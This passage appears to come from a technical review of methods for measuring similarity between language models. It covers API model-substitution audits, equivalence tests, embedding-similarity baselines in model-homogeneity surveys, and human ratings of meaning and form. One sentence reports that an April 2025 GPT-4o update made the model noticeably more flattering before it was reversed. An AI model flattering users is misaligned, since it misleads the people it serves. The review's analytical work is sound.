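The test gave strong evidence of a difference for nearly all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a different actual one among 16 recent models. For the four models studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. So 250 very short answers are enough to tell most current models apart, even though the questions have almost nothing to do with what people use the models for.

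Miao and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed only its settings. Under every minor change, such as adding a neutral instruction or slightly adjusting the temperature, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. With moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly or in a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. All these failures reflected real changes in the distribution of responses, so a failed test does not by itself show that the model has changed.

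The second audit from October 2026 makes allowance for such variation from the start. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, replace the usual null hypothesis with a composite one, that the responses come from the advertised model under *some* legitimate configuration. Their method has three steps:

1. It scores each response by how improbable the advertised model finds it, compared with what is normal for that model's own text.
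2. It finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which absorbs most of the effect of harmless settings.
3. It counts the responses that still look highly unusual, and compares the count with the highest level expected under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Across 26 honest services running a Qwen or a Gemma model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. But when the list of configurations left out settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, the method raised a false alarm on the Qwen developer's own service 26.9% of the time, because the developer uses such a setting.

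Allowing for legitimate variation reduces a test's power. When another model wrote a tenth of 200 responses, the method detected it between 33% and 100% of the time in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and request type. It almost never did so in the remaining combination, where the other model was the previous release of the advertised one. The MMD test with the Hamming kernel, adjusted to tolerate the same configurations, never detected the other model. That comparison used two responses per prompt instead of the usual ten, but a separate check with ten gave the same result. These findings don't contradict the earlier results, because a 10% mixture is much harder to detect than a complete swap.

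Hardware also adds some variation. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that for one Qwen model, a test that had to accept honest runs on two types of graphics chip was less able to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. They reduce the problem by using the same random numbers to sample from both copies of the model, after which more than 98% of tokens match exactly. This works for two copies of one model but would not help much with a base model and an aligned one, because their probabilities differ.

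A model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed distribution either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that companies routinely update hosted models without changing their names. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI models over two months and checked the label that identifies the configuration used for each response. No model kept a stable configuration, including versions with a fixed date in their name. A researcher who samples two hosted models months apart may therefore be measuring the effect of an update.

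The claim that the base model matches the aligned one under at least one prompt has the same form as Mei and colleagues' composite hypothesis. To refute it, a researcher would have to reject a match under every prompt in an agreed set. Supporting it requires a different kind of test, because failing to reject a match is weak evidence that the models match.

### Testing for sameness within a margin

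An ordinary two-sample test starts by assuming that the two models are the same, so a researcher can seem to confirm this by collecting too little data. This happened in the bread example, which used four responses per model. But no two real models have exactly the same distribution, and Liu and Gandy (2026) note in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any hypothesis of perfect equality. The result then depends more on sample size than on how similar the models are.

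An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The researcher first states a margin $\theta$, the smallest difference that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the real difference is at least that large:

$$H_0: D(P, Q) \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D(P, Q) < \theta.$$

Here $D$ is any measure of distance, such as MMD. Rejecting this null hypothesis is positive evidence that the models differ by less than the margin, and the 5% limit now applies to false claims of similarity. A small sample makes similarity harder to establish.

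To show that two averages differ by less than a chosen margin, researchers often use two one-sided tests. One test rules out a difference above the margin, and the other rules out a difference below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

On LIMA-OE, for example, the hinted Llama 2's average similarity to the teacher was 0.28, which is 0.06 below the teacher's self-similarity. The study does not report how much this gap varies between questions. If the standard deviation were 0.08, 50 questions would give a 90% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.08 for the gap. An ordinary test would reject equality, because the interval excludes zero. An equivalence test would support the claim of similarity with a margin of 0.10 but not with a margin of 0.05. Whether the base model is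 "as similar" therefore depends on the margin, which the researchers did not have to choose.

An ordinary test can find a difference even when the same data pass an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared how well models do in the two languages, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models in the equivalence test passed. For four of them, an ordinary test also found a difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

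A small change in the margin can change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their average prediction error. Five of the pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can get almost any answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin at which the data support equivalence. In the Llama 2 example that would be about 0.08, and readers could decide whether a gap of that size matters.

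Showing that two models differ by less than a narrow margin takes a lot of data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that compressing a model causes "negligible" harm. In one comparison of two compression methods, showing that their accuracy differs by less than 2 points would have taken 2,730 test questions, nearly three times as many as the evaluation used. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 1 point would take about 11,000, whereas LIMA-OE has 50.

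Liu and Gandy developed equivalence tests for whole distributions, based on MMD. One version uses a bell-curve approximation and is quite powerful, but with a small margin it can declare different distributions equivalent more often than it should. Another resamples the data, which controls this error better but has less power. They also suggest setting the margin to the smallest value at which the test has a chosen level of power. A margin chosen this way depends on the amount of data and may bear little relation to the size of difference a user would notice.

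For base and aligned models, a more meaningful margin might be the distance between two chatbots that people regard as interchangeable. The LIMA-OE distances show that the result would depend on which chatbot is used as the standard. Llama 2 with examples of its teacher's answers is at 0.13, which would be inside the margin set by GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.18) but outside the one set by Mistral Instruct (0.11), even before allowing for sampling error.

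## Surveys of many models using embedding similarity

Measures based on word counts give paraphrases low scores. "Keep it in a paper bag" and "Store the loaf in brown paper" offer nearly the same advice, but they share only one of six distinct stems, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.17. Researchers use embedding similarity to recognize such pairs. It also takes little compute, so it is practical for surveys of dozens of models. The best known of these surveys, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), concluded that models from rival companies give strikingly similar responses. Whether the survey's scores support that conclusion depends mainly on the lower reference level, the score that counts as no special similarity.

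### How a text becomes a vector

An encoder is a neural network that computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a text, taking the surrounding tokens into account. An embedding model combines these vectors into one for the whole text, often by averaging them. Developers usually train the encoder so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A vector typically has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have an obvious meaning individually.

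The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding model represented each text as two numbers, giving "Keep it in a paper bag" the vector (3, 4), "Keep it in the freezer" (4, 3) and "How do I keep cheese fresh?" (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The two pieces of advice have a cosine of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96, while the paper bag advice and the question have a cosine of (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25 = 0.

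Suppose another embedding model gives the same vectors but adds a third number, 10, to each one. The cosines become 0.99 and 0.80. If the third number is 50, even the paper bag and the cheese question have a cosine of 0.99. The vectors differ exactly as much as before, but they now share a large component that mostly determines the cosine.

### Why 0.99 can be a low score

Something like this probably happened in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four open models 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared each short answer with a summary of the human replies. All four models had an average cosine similarity between 0.991 and 0.995. But they scored between 0.6% and 7.6% on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words that penalizes short answers, and below 1% on BLEU-4, which also counts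 shared sequences of up to four words.

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models paraphrase the human replies and preserve their meaning, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. When asked about the strangest unsolved mystery, a model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary of human replies mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among other things, but not Earhart, yet the pair scored 0.995. In another example, a list of office words such as "meeting" and "deadline" scored 0.98 against a summary of the kinds of reply people had given.

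The researchers averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose encoder. In many such encoders, a few very large components dominate the cosine, as the third number did in the bread example. The study reports no scores for answers paired with summaries from other questions, so there is no low baseline to compare with its 0.99. Such mismatched pairs might well have scored nearly as high.

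Encoders designed for comparing texts produce more widely spread scores, but the scales still differ from one encoder to another. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, computed the similarity of the same responses with three embedding models.

| Embedding model | Two responses from one AI model | Responses from two people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
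| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |

In all three, one AI model's responses resemble each other more than different people's do. But a score of 0.72 would be well above the human level on the first scale and slightly below it on the second, so a threshold set for one embedding model can't be used with another.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues tested whether aligned models give varied responses when a request has many good answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for the survey, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life." More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers computed cosine similarities between the responses' embeddings, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

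They treated an average above 0.8 as a sign of strong repetition. A model's self-similarity on a prompt passed this threshold in 79% of cases in their main results, and in 70% across the longer list of models in the appendix. The average cross-similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had a cross-similarity of 0.81, compared with self-similarities of 0.88 and 0.86.

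There is a measurable distance between the two models despite their cross-similarity of 0.81. Their squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.882 + 0.863 − 2 × 0.814 = 0.117, compared with 0.042 for the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

As in the imitation study, these distances can rank pairs differently from cross-similarities. The aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B have a cross-similarity of only 0.73, but their squared distance is just 0.089 because their self-similarities are also lower, at 0.81 and 0.75.

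Karev and Xu (2025), in *ConSCompF*, correct for variety differently. For each prompt, they average each model's response vectors and take the cosine $s$ between the two averages. They also compute $c$, the mean of the two models' self-similarities. The prompt's score is $sc + (1 - c)$, and the final score is the average over prompts. The formula is meant to avoid penalizing models on prompts that invite creative answers, but it does this by pulling the score toward 1 whenever responses vary. For example, if $c$ is 0.2 and $s$ is only 0.3, the score is still 0.86. This makes the method risky for base models, whose responses vary a lot.

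### Different answers to the same prompt

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of responses to different prompts, which mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.2. A reanalysis from September 2026 argues that this baseline is far too easy to exceed. The baseline includes, for example, a blurb for an invented religion paired with a paragraph about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be much more similar, because they would share a subject, a format and many words.

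The reanalysis used a stricter reference, which was two responses to the *same* prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues shared the responses of 43 models for this purpose. For 15 prompts, the reanalysis identified different ideas by having the AI model Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses per prompt and sort them by main idea. For 50 prompts, it used an algorithm to group the responses by their embeddings and compared responses from different groups.

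| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

Most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.8 therefore comes merely from answering the same prompt. Two responses can pass the 0.8 threshold even when one is about a river and the other about a thief.

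The second method is somewhat circular because it uses embeddings both to form the groups and to score them. Sorting by Claude avoids this, but the result depends on how finely Claude divides the ideas. If Claude split one idea into several, some pairs that share an idea would count as different and raise the reference level. The two methods give nearly the same median, which is reassuring.

A real effect remains, since pairs from one model pass 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different groups, and about three times as often as pairs that Claude judged to express different ideas. The figures in the last row also come from sampling settings that Jiang and colleagues chose to increase variety, so the usual settings would give at least as large a gap. If one model's different-idea pairs pass 0.8 no more often than those in the reanalysis, at least 43% to 52% of the model's pairs must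 express the same idea. That condition may not hold, because most of the different-idea pairs in the reanalysis combine responses from two models, and a model's style could make its own responses more similar even when the ideas differ.

The stricter reference varies widely between prompts. With the grouping method, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of them. On those 11 prompts, an average of 0.8 would be lower than expected for different ideas, so a single threshold for all prompts makes little sense.

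Cosine is also only a moderate guide to whether two responses share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another part of the reanalysis, the researchers asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve topics, then reworded the request to encourage originality. When the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

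For some prompts, reading the responses shows more convergence than the original study described. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Claude labeled 2,150 of these responses, 90% used the river, 3% involved weaving, and there were many other rare alternatives. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics in the newer sample. The most common idea about time appeared in 68% of the responses on that topic, while the most common idea about nature appeared in 23%.

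Jiang and colleagues released a revised version of their paper in October 2026. In it, they acknowledge that pairs from different prompts are not a matched baseline and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. They don't cite the reanalysis and do not appear to have published a direct reply. Their main conclusion is still that models show a pronounced hivemind effect.

### Counting the models behind the closest responses

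The original study includes a statistic that needs no threshold. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8 models.

If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, the 50 closest responses would all come from one model, and the count would be 1. The researchers found a higher count and took it as evidence that models often become hard to tell apart. But they didn't say what the count would be if it made no difference which model wrote a response. The reanalysis includes that figure. Each of the 25 models has a 12.5% chance of being absent from a random draw of 50 responses from the pool, so the expected count is 25 × 0.875, or about 22.

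A count of 8 is a third of the way from 1 to 22, so the models' responses overlap but are far from fully mixed. This is consistent with the finding that classifiers nearly always identified which chatbot had written a response. Two models can express a similar idea in recognizably different wording.

Neither extreme is a realistic expectation, though. Models that repeat themselves a lot are more likely to supply the closest 50 responses, so those responses are not a random draw. A better reference would be the count for 25 people who each answered the prompt many times, but nobody has collected such data.

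### How similar are people's answers?

Calling models homogeneous implies that people would be more varied. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), in *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for artificial hivemind effect*, suggests that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. The award-winning study didn't test this. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so a group of human writers might favor it too. The reanalysis team tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

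Davey and colleagues found a way around this by using an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. With the same embedding model as the original study, the averages were:

- **Two different people:** 0.657
- **Two different models:** 0.750
- **The same model twice:** 0.857

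The fairest comparison is between the first two figures, since both involve two different authors. Answers from two models are more alike than answers from two people, by 0.093, and this was true in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. This is the best evidence so far that the hivemind effect isn't only a result of answering the same prompt, because the people also answered the same prompt.

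The size of the effect is less certain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and chatbots share a style of lists and polite explanations that people don't usually use. When Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters, the difference between one model's answers and different people's barely changed. They didn't repeat this check for the comparison between different models, and they ran that comparison with only one embedding model. Some of the 0.093 could therefore reflect length and style rather than a narrower range of ideas.

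Low similarity can reflect broken output rather than variety. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less similar to each other than people were. All eight included one of two very small models, whose responses in languages other than English broke down into incoherent text. A badly prompted base model could look diverse for the same reason.

### Choosing the lower reference for a base model

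These surveys cover aligned models, and Jiang and colleagues leave base models to future work. But anyone who uses embeddings to compare a base model with its aligned version also has to choose a reference level, and that choice can change the conclusion.

Suppose the aligned model has a self-similarity of 0.86 on some prompt, which serves as the upper reference, and a cross-similarity of 0.80 with the base model. If the lower reference is 0.11, from responses to unrelated prompts, the base model is 92% of the way from the lower reference to the upper one. If the lower reference is 0.71, from different answers to the same prompt, the base model is only 60% of the way. A base model that stayed on topic but never expressed the aligned model's idea would have a cross-similarity of about 0.71, which is about 80% on the first scale and 0% on the second.

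A claim that two models behave alike should therefore use the similarity of different answers to the same prompt as its lower reference. For the bread question, this means comparing responses that recommend a paper bag with ones that recommend the freezer. The researcher needs to estimate this similarity separately for each prompt, using the same embedding model and responses of similar length and style. A person or a separate model should read the text to decide which answers count as different, so that the grouping does not depend on the embeddings. If the aligned model always gives the same answer, the alternatives have to come from other models or people.

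Differences in the prompts also affect similarity. Jiang and colleagues had 42 models answer 30 prompts and several paraphrases of each. Responses to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for responses to different wordings. Lake and colleagues added examples to their base models' prompts, making them much longer than a paraphrase would be, so some of the loss of similarity could come from the prompt. Giving the aligned model the same examples would show how much.

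A content hint causes the opposite problem. It gives the base model the idea, so a score above the lower reference would mainly show that the model followed the hint.

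## Human judgments of similarity and measures of separate features

Claims that two models behave alike are usually about what users experience, so human ratings are a natural check on similarity scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of responses and compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures. People's ratings reflected both what the texts said and how they looked. Embedding similarity captured content only moderately and appearance hardly at all. When the researchers applied the 25 measures to 18 recent models, how alike the models seemed depended heavily on the measure.

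### Rating meaning and form separately

The study used 90 pairs of responses from the data behind the Artificial Hivemind survey. Both responses in a pair answered the same open-ended question. The researchers chose pairs with a wide range of embedding similarity, leaving out the top and bottom 5%. They also edited some responses to vary features such as headings and bullet points without changing the content.

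Eight people took part, with three rating each pair. In the first round they scored overall similarity from 1 (as unlike as the question allowed) to 5 (almost the same). A day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form. They received the instructions for the second round only when it began, so the distinction between meaning and form couldn't influence their overall ratings. A score of 1 describes different answers to the same question rather than unrelated texts, so the overall scale already includes the stricter kind of lower reference.

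Overall ratings depended mainly on meaning. Qiu and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between meaning and overall similarity was 0.71 after they controlled for form. Form also had an effect, with a correlation of 0.33 after they controlled for meaning.

Three extra pairs support the same conclusion. The researchers chose pairs of responses with low embedding similarity and gave both responses the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings and closings. These pairs scored lower for meaning than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity (2.1 against 2.6) but higher for form (3.9 against 2.7) and slightly higher overall (2.4 against 2.1). The similar form seems to have raised the overall score more than the difference in content lowered it, although three pairs are not much evidence.

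### Which automatic measures agree with people

The table shows how well some of the automatic measures track the human ratings.

| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole responses | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.593 | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| BLEU (shared sequences of up to four words) | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-L (longest run of words in the same order, gaps allowed) | 0.581 | 0.525 | 0.260 |
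| Mix of punctuation marks | 0.547 | 0.485 | 0.309 |
| Whether both or neither use a list | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.590 |

Embedding similarity had a moderate correlation with judged meaning, and its correlation with judged form was not statistically significant. Sentence-by-sentence matching did better on meaning with the same embedding model. For each sentence in the first response, it finds the closest sentence in the second and records their cosine. The average of these cosines is $P$, and the same procedure in the other direction gives $R$. The score is

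$$\text{InfoMatch} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose one response is "Keep it in a paper bag" and the other adds a second sentence, "Never put it in the fridge." If the extra sentence has a cosine of 0.5 with the paper bag advice, then $P$ is 1, $R$ is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the score is 0.86. The score is below 1 because the second response includes advice that the first doesn't.

A vector for a whole response can miss such differences. One pair in the study explained linear graphs, which are points joined in a single line. The first response was long and had headings, a worked example with four points, and lists of properties, applications and related concepts. The second was short and included the claim that every point connects to two others, although the end points in its own five-point example connect to only one. The pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the three raters scored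 its overall similarity 3, 1 and 2 out of 5, an average of 2. Their average score for meaning was 3, and all three gave form a 1.

The advantage of sentence matching (0.606 against 0.417) is uncertain because, with only 90 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.46 to 0.72 and 0.22 to 0.59). The comparison may also have put whole-response embeddings at a disadvantage. The researchers had deliberately varied the formatting of some pairs, and the software computed these embeddings on the raw text, whereas it removed headings, bold type and other markup before matching sentences or counting shared words.

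A measure can also correlate with judged meaning without measuring meaning. The mix of commas, colons and question marks had a correlation of 0.485 with the meaning ratings, slightly higher than embeddings did. An embedding model trained to recognize writing style reached 0.415, about the same as the general one. Presumably, responses that are alike in one respect tend to be alike in others.

The ratings were noisy. Two people's meaning ratings had a correlation of only 0.445, compared with 0.688 for form. If the correlation between two raters is $r$, even a perfect measure can be expected to have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{3r/(1+2r)}$ with the average of three raters. For meaning this is 0.84, so 0.606 should be compared with 0.84 rather than 1. The raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 test ratings where the two responses were identical, so they were not careless. They seem to have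 disagreed about what counts as the same meaning.

Measures rank differently on other kinds of text. *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of student essays with feedback, compared automatic scores with people's ratings of how similar two pieces of feedback were. BLEU, which did well in Qiu and colleagues' study, had a correlation below 0.1. Several embedding methods were below 0.3, and the best reached 0.67 only after the researchers put a description of the text in front of each comment. *StructSim* (2026) supports the case for comparing texts in parts. It splits an idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, and it agreed with experts' judgments 31% better than whole-text embeddings did.

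These results are evidence against using any single score in place of human judgment. They also show a weakness in the imitation study's GPT-4 ratings, which combined content and format in one number.

### A scale from random pairs to a model's own responses

To compare features as different as vocabulary and length, Qiu and colleagues expressed each one as a distance and put the distances on a common scale:

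$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two responses from one model to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between responses from two different models to the same prompt. $D_{\text{random}}$ is computed from 10,000 pairs of responses drawn from all prompts and models. If $N$ is 1, another model's response is as close as a second response from the same model. If $N$ is 0, it is no closer than a random response.

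The 18 models were all aligned. Fifteen were open models from five families, and the others were small commercial versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. Each gave at least 30 usable responses to each of 279 prompts. For embeddings, the distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. That gives

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.91,$$

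or 0.905 with unrounded distances. Other features gave very different values.

| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
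| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Formulaic opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Formulaic closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

A formulaic opening is a phrase such as "That's a great question", and a formulaic closing is one such as "I hope this helps". For these features, and for lists and headings, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one response has the feature. For headings, the distance is 8% between responses from the same model and 40% between responses from two different models.

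None of the 25 features reached 1, so strictly speaking the models were less alike than a model is to itself on everything the study measured. Seven features scored above 0.7, including embeddings, emotional tone and the mix of parts of speech. A researcher who measured only those seven could reasonably report that the models are nearly interchangeable, but measuring headings, openings and closings would show that each model has a distinct style. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

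The first half of that conclusion depends partly on the random pairs, which are nearly all answers to different prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reference too easy to beat when they reanalyzed the hivemind survey in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Suppose that different answers to the same prompt were on average 0.30 apart in embeddings. With that as the reference, $N$ would fall from 0.905 to (0.30 − 0.176)/(0.30 − 0.101), or 0.62. A stricter reference would also lower the scores for word overlap, so the order of the features might well stay the same. But 0.905 by itself overstates how close the models are, since in embeddings a response from another model was 74% farther away than a second response from the same model.

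$N$ has a different problem at the bottom of the table. Suppose a feature depended only on the model and not on the prompt, as a fixed sign-off would. About one random pair in 18 would come from a single model and the rest from two different models, so $D_{\text{random}}$ would be $(D_{\text{intra}} + 17D_{\text{inter}})/18$. $N$ would then be −1/17, or about −0.06, whether the models differed a lot or only slightly. The low scores for openings and closings therefore partly reflect how little they depend on the prompt. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such features, and recommend treating $N$ as a relative ranking and reading it alongside the raw distances. The raw distances still show a clear difference between models. Two responses from the same model differ in whether they have a formulaic opening 7% of the time, compared with 32% for responses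 from two different models.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) found similarly large differences in writing style between models. Six recent models wrote about four topics, such as climate and maths anxiety. One model used just over 1,200 contractions per million words, while another used more than 30,000.

In a small experiment for *Are all LLMs the same?*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) compared the content of responses regardless of wording. Kayser-Bril asked chatbots for lists of 200 dates in world history and matched the events by date, so two descriptions of the bombing of Hiroshima counted as the same event even if the models worded them differently. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18% of their events on average, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14%. The overlap between the two companies' models was fairly close to ChatGPT's overlap with itself, but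 both were low.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models are converging by comparing fifteen of the models, one release per year from each of the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families. Within a single model, distances changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so models have become more repetitive. Between models, distances changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14, so the models have become less alike on most of these measures.

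| Feature | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Embeddings | −10.0% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Formulaic opening | +85.1% |
| Formulaic closing | +169.0% |

Embedding similarity and sentence-matching scores moved in opposite directions, although both used the same embedding model. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as models increasingly agreeing in general meaning while their details diverge. Differences in response length may instead explain part of the result. The gap in length between models grew by almost a third, and a longer response contains more sentences with no close match in a shorter one. This lowers the sentence-matching score even if the models agree on everything they both mention.

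The counts of 17 and 14 also need some caution, because they give equal weight to every measure even though some measures overlap, such as whether a response uses a list and how many items the list has. The significance tests show that the changes would probably hold for other prompts, but not that they would hold for other models. The five families give only ten pairs of models in each year, and the models' sizes and designs changed between releases.

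In a larger survey, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that responses from different developers' models had become more similar over time. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by 12 developers, using 100 open-ended prompts from the hivemind survey and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They sorted the models by release date into nine groups and measured the embedding distance between models from different developers within each group. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended prompts, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different models representing each developer.

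Like Qiu and colleagues, Patel and colleagues found that models grew closer in embeddings. Patel and colleagues used no other measure, so they couldn't tell whether wording and layout also converged, and they suggest adding word overlap and structural features in future work. They also collected only one response per model and prompt, so they couldn't measure self-similarity or tell whether similarity between models grew faster than self-similarity.

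The claim about base models uses self-similarity as its standard, and that standard is changing. Qiu and colleagues measured, among other things, how common a response's words are in everyday English. Between 2024 and 2026, the average distance on this measure fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within a model and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between models. A prompted base model at a distance of 0.090 from its teacher would have met the standard for a typical 2024 model but failed it for a typical 2026 one, even though it imitated its teacher equally closely. Changes in self-similarity can also lower $N$ when models stay equally far apart, so Qiu and colleagues relied on raw distances to study trends.

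### Where in training the differences appear

Models released at different times differ in many ways, including their data, design and training methods. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, analyzed the grammar of opening paragraphs that models wrote for news stories. Newer aligned models used a narrower range of constructions than base models from 2023, while the range in *New York Times* articles barely changed. But the two groups of models differed in generation, training stage and prompting, so the study can't show which of these caused the narrowing.

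Comparing saved versions of one model from successive stages of training is a cleaner test. Qiu and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 (7B) and Tülu 3 (8B), whose developers published a version after each stage. They measured the distance between the two models after instruction tuning, after preference alignment, and after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. The embedding distance fell from 0.252 to 0.172 and then to 0.164. The models also grew closer in sentence matching and word overlap. The Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so overlapping training data may explain some of this convergence.

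Over the same stages, the two models grew further apart in their use of headings and of formulaic openings and closings. Many of these differences were already large after instruction tuning. The models became more alike in the number of list items they used, while the difference in their range of vocabulary first grew and then shrank. Later training therefore seems to make models' content more similar without giving them the same style.

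Qiu and colleagues also sampled the two base models, but only as a reference, not as a first stage. They put three example questions and answers in each base model's prompt because a base model tends to be unstable when given only a question. The aligned versions received no examples, so any difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version could come from the training or from the examples. For this reason, Fortier and colleagues left base models out when they compared the same stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

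The researchers discarded responses that were off topic, unfinished or full of stray text, and the share they discarded depended on the choice of examples. When the examples contained no formatting marks, the researchers discarded 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's responses and 18% of those from Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3. When the same examples included marks for lists and bold type, the share fell to 9% for each. For most aligned models it was below 4%. Removing bad responses prevents gibberish from counting as variety, but it also makes a base model look more like an assistant than it is.

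This objection is weaker against the imitation study. Lake and colleagues wanted to know what a prompt can get a base model to do, so the prompt was part of what they were testing. The objection would matter if someone used their scores to estimate how much training changed the model.

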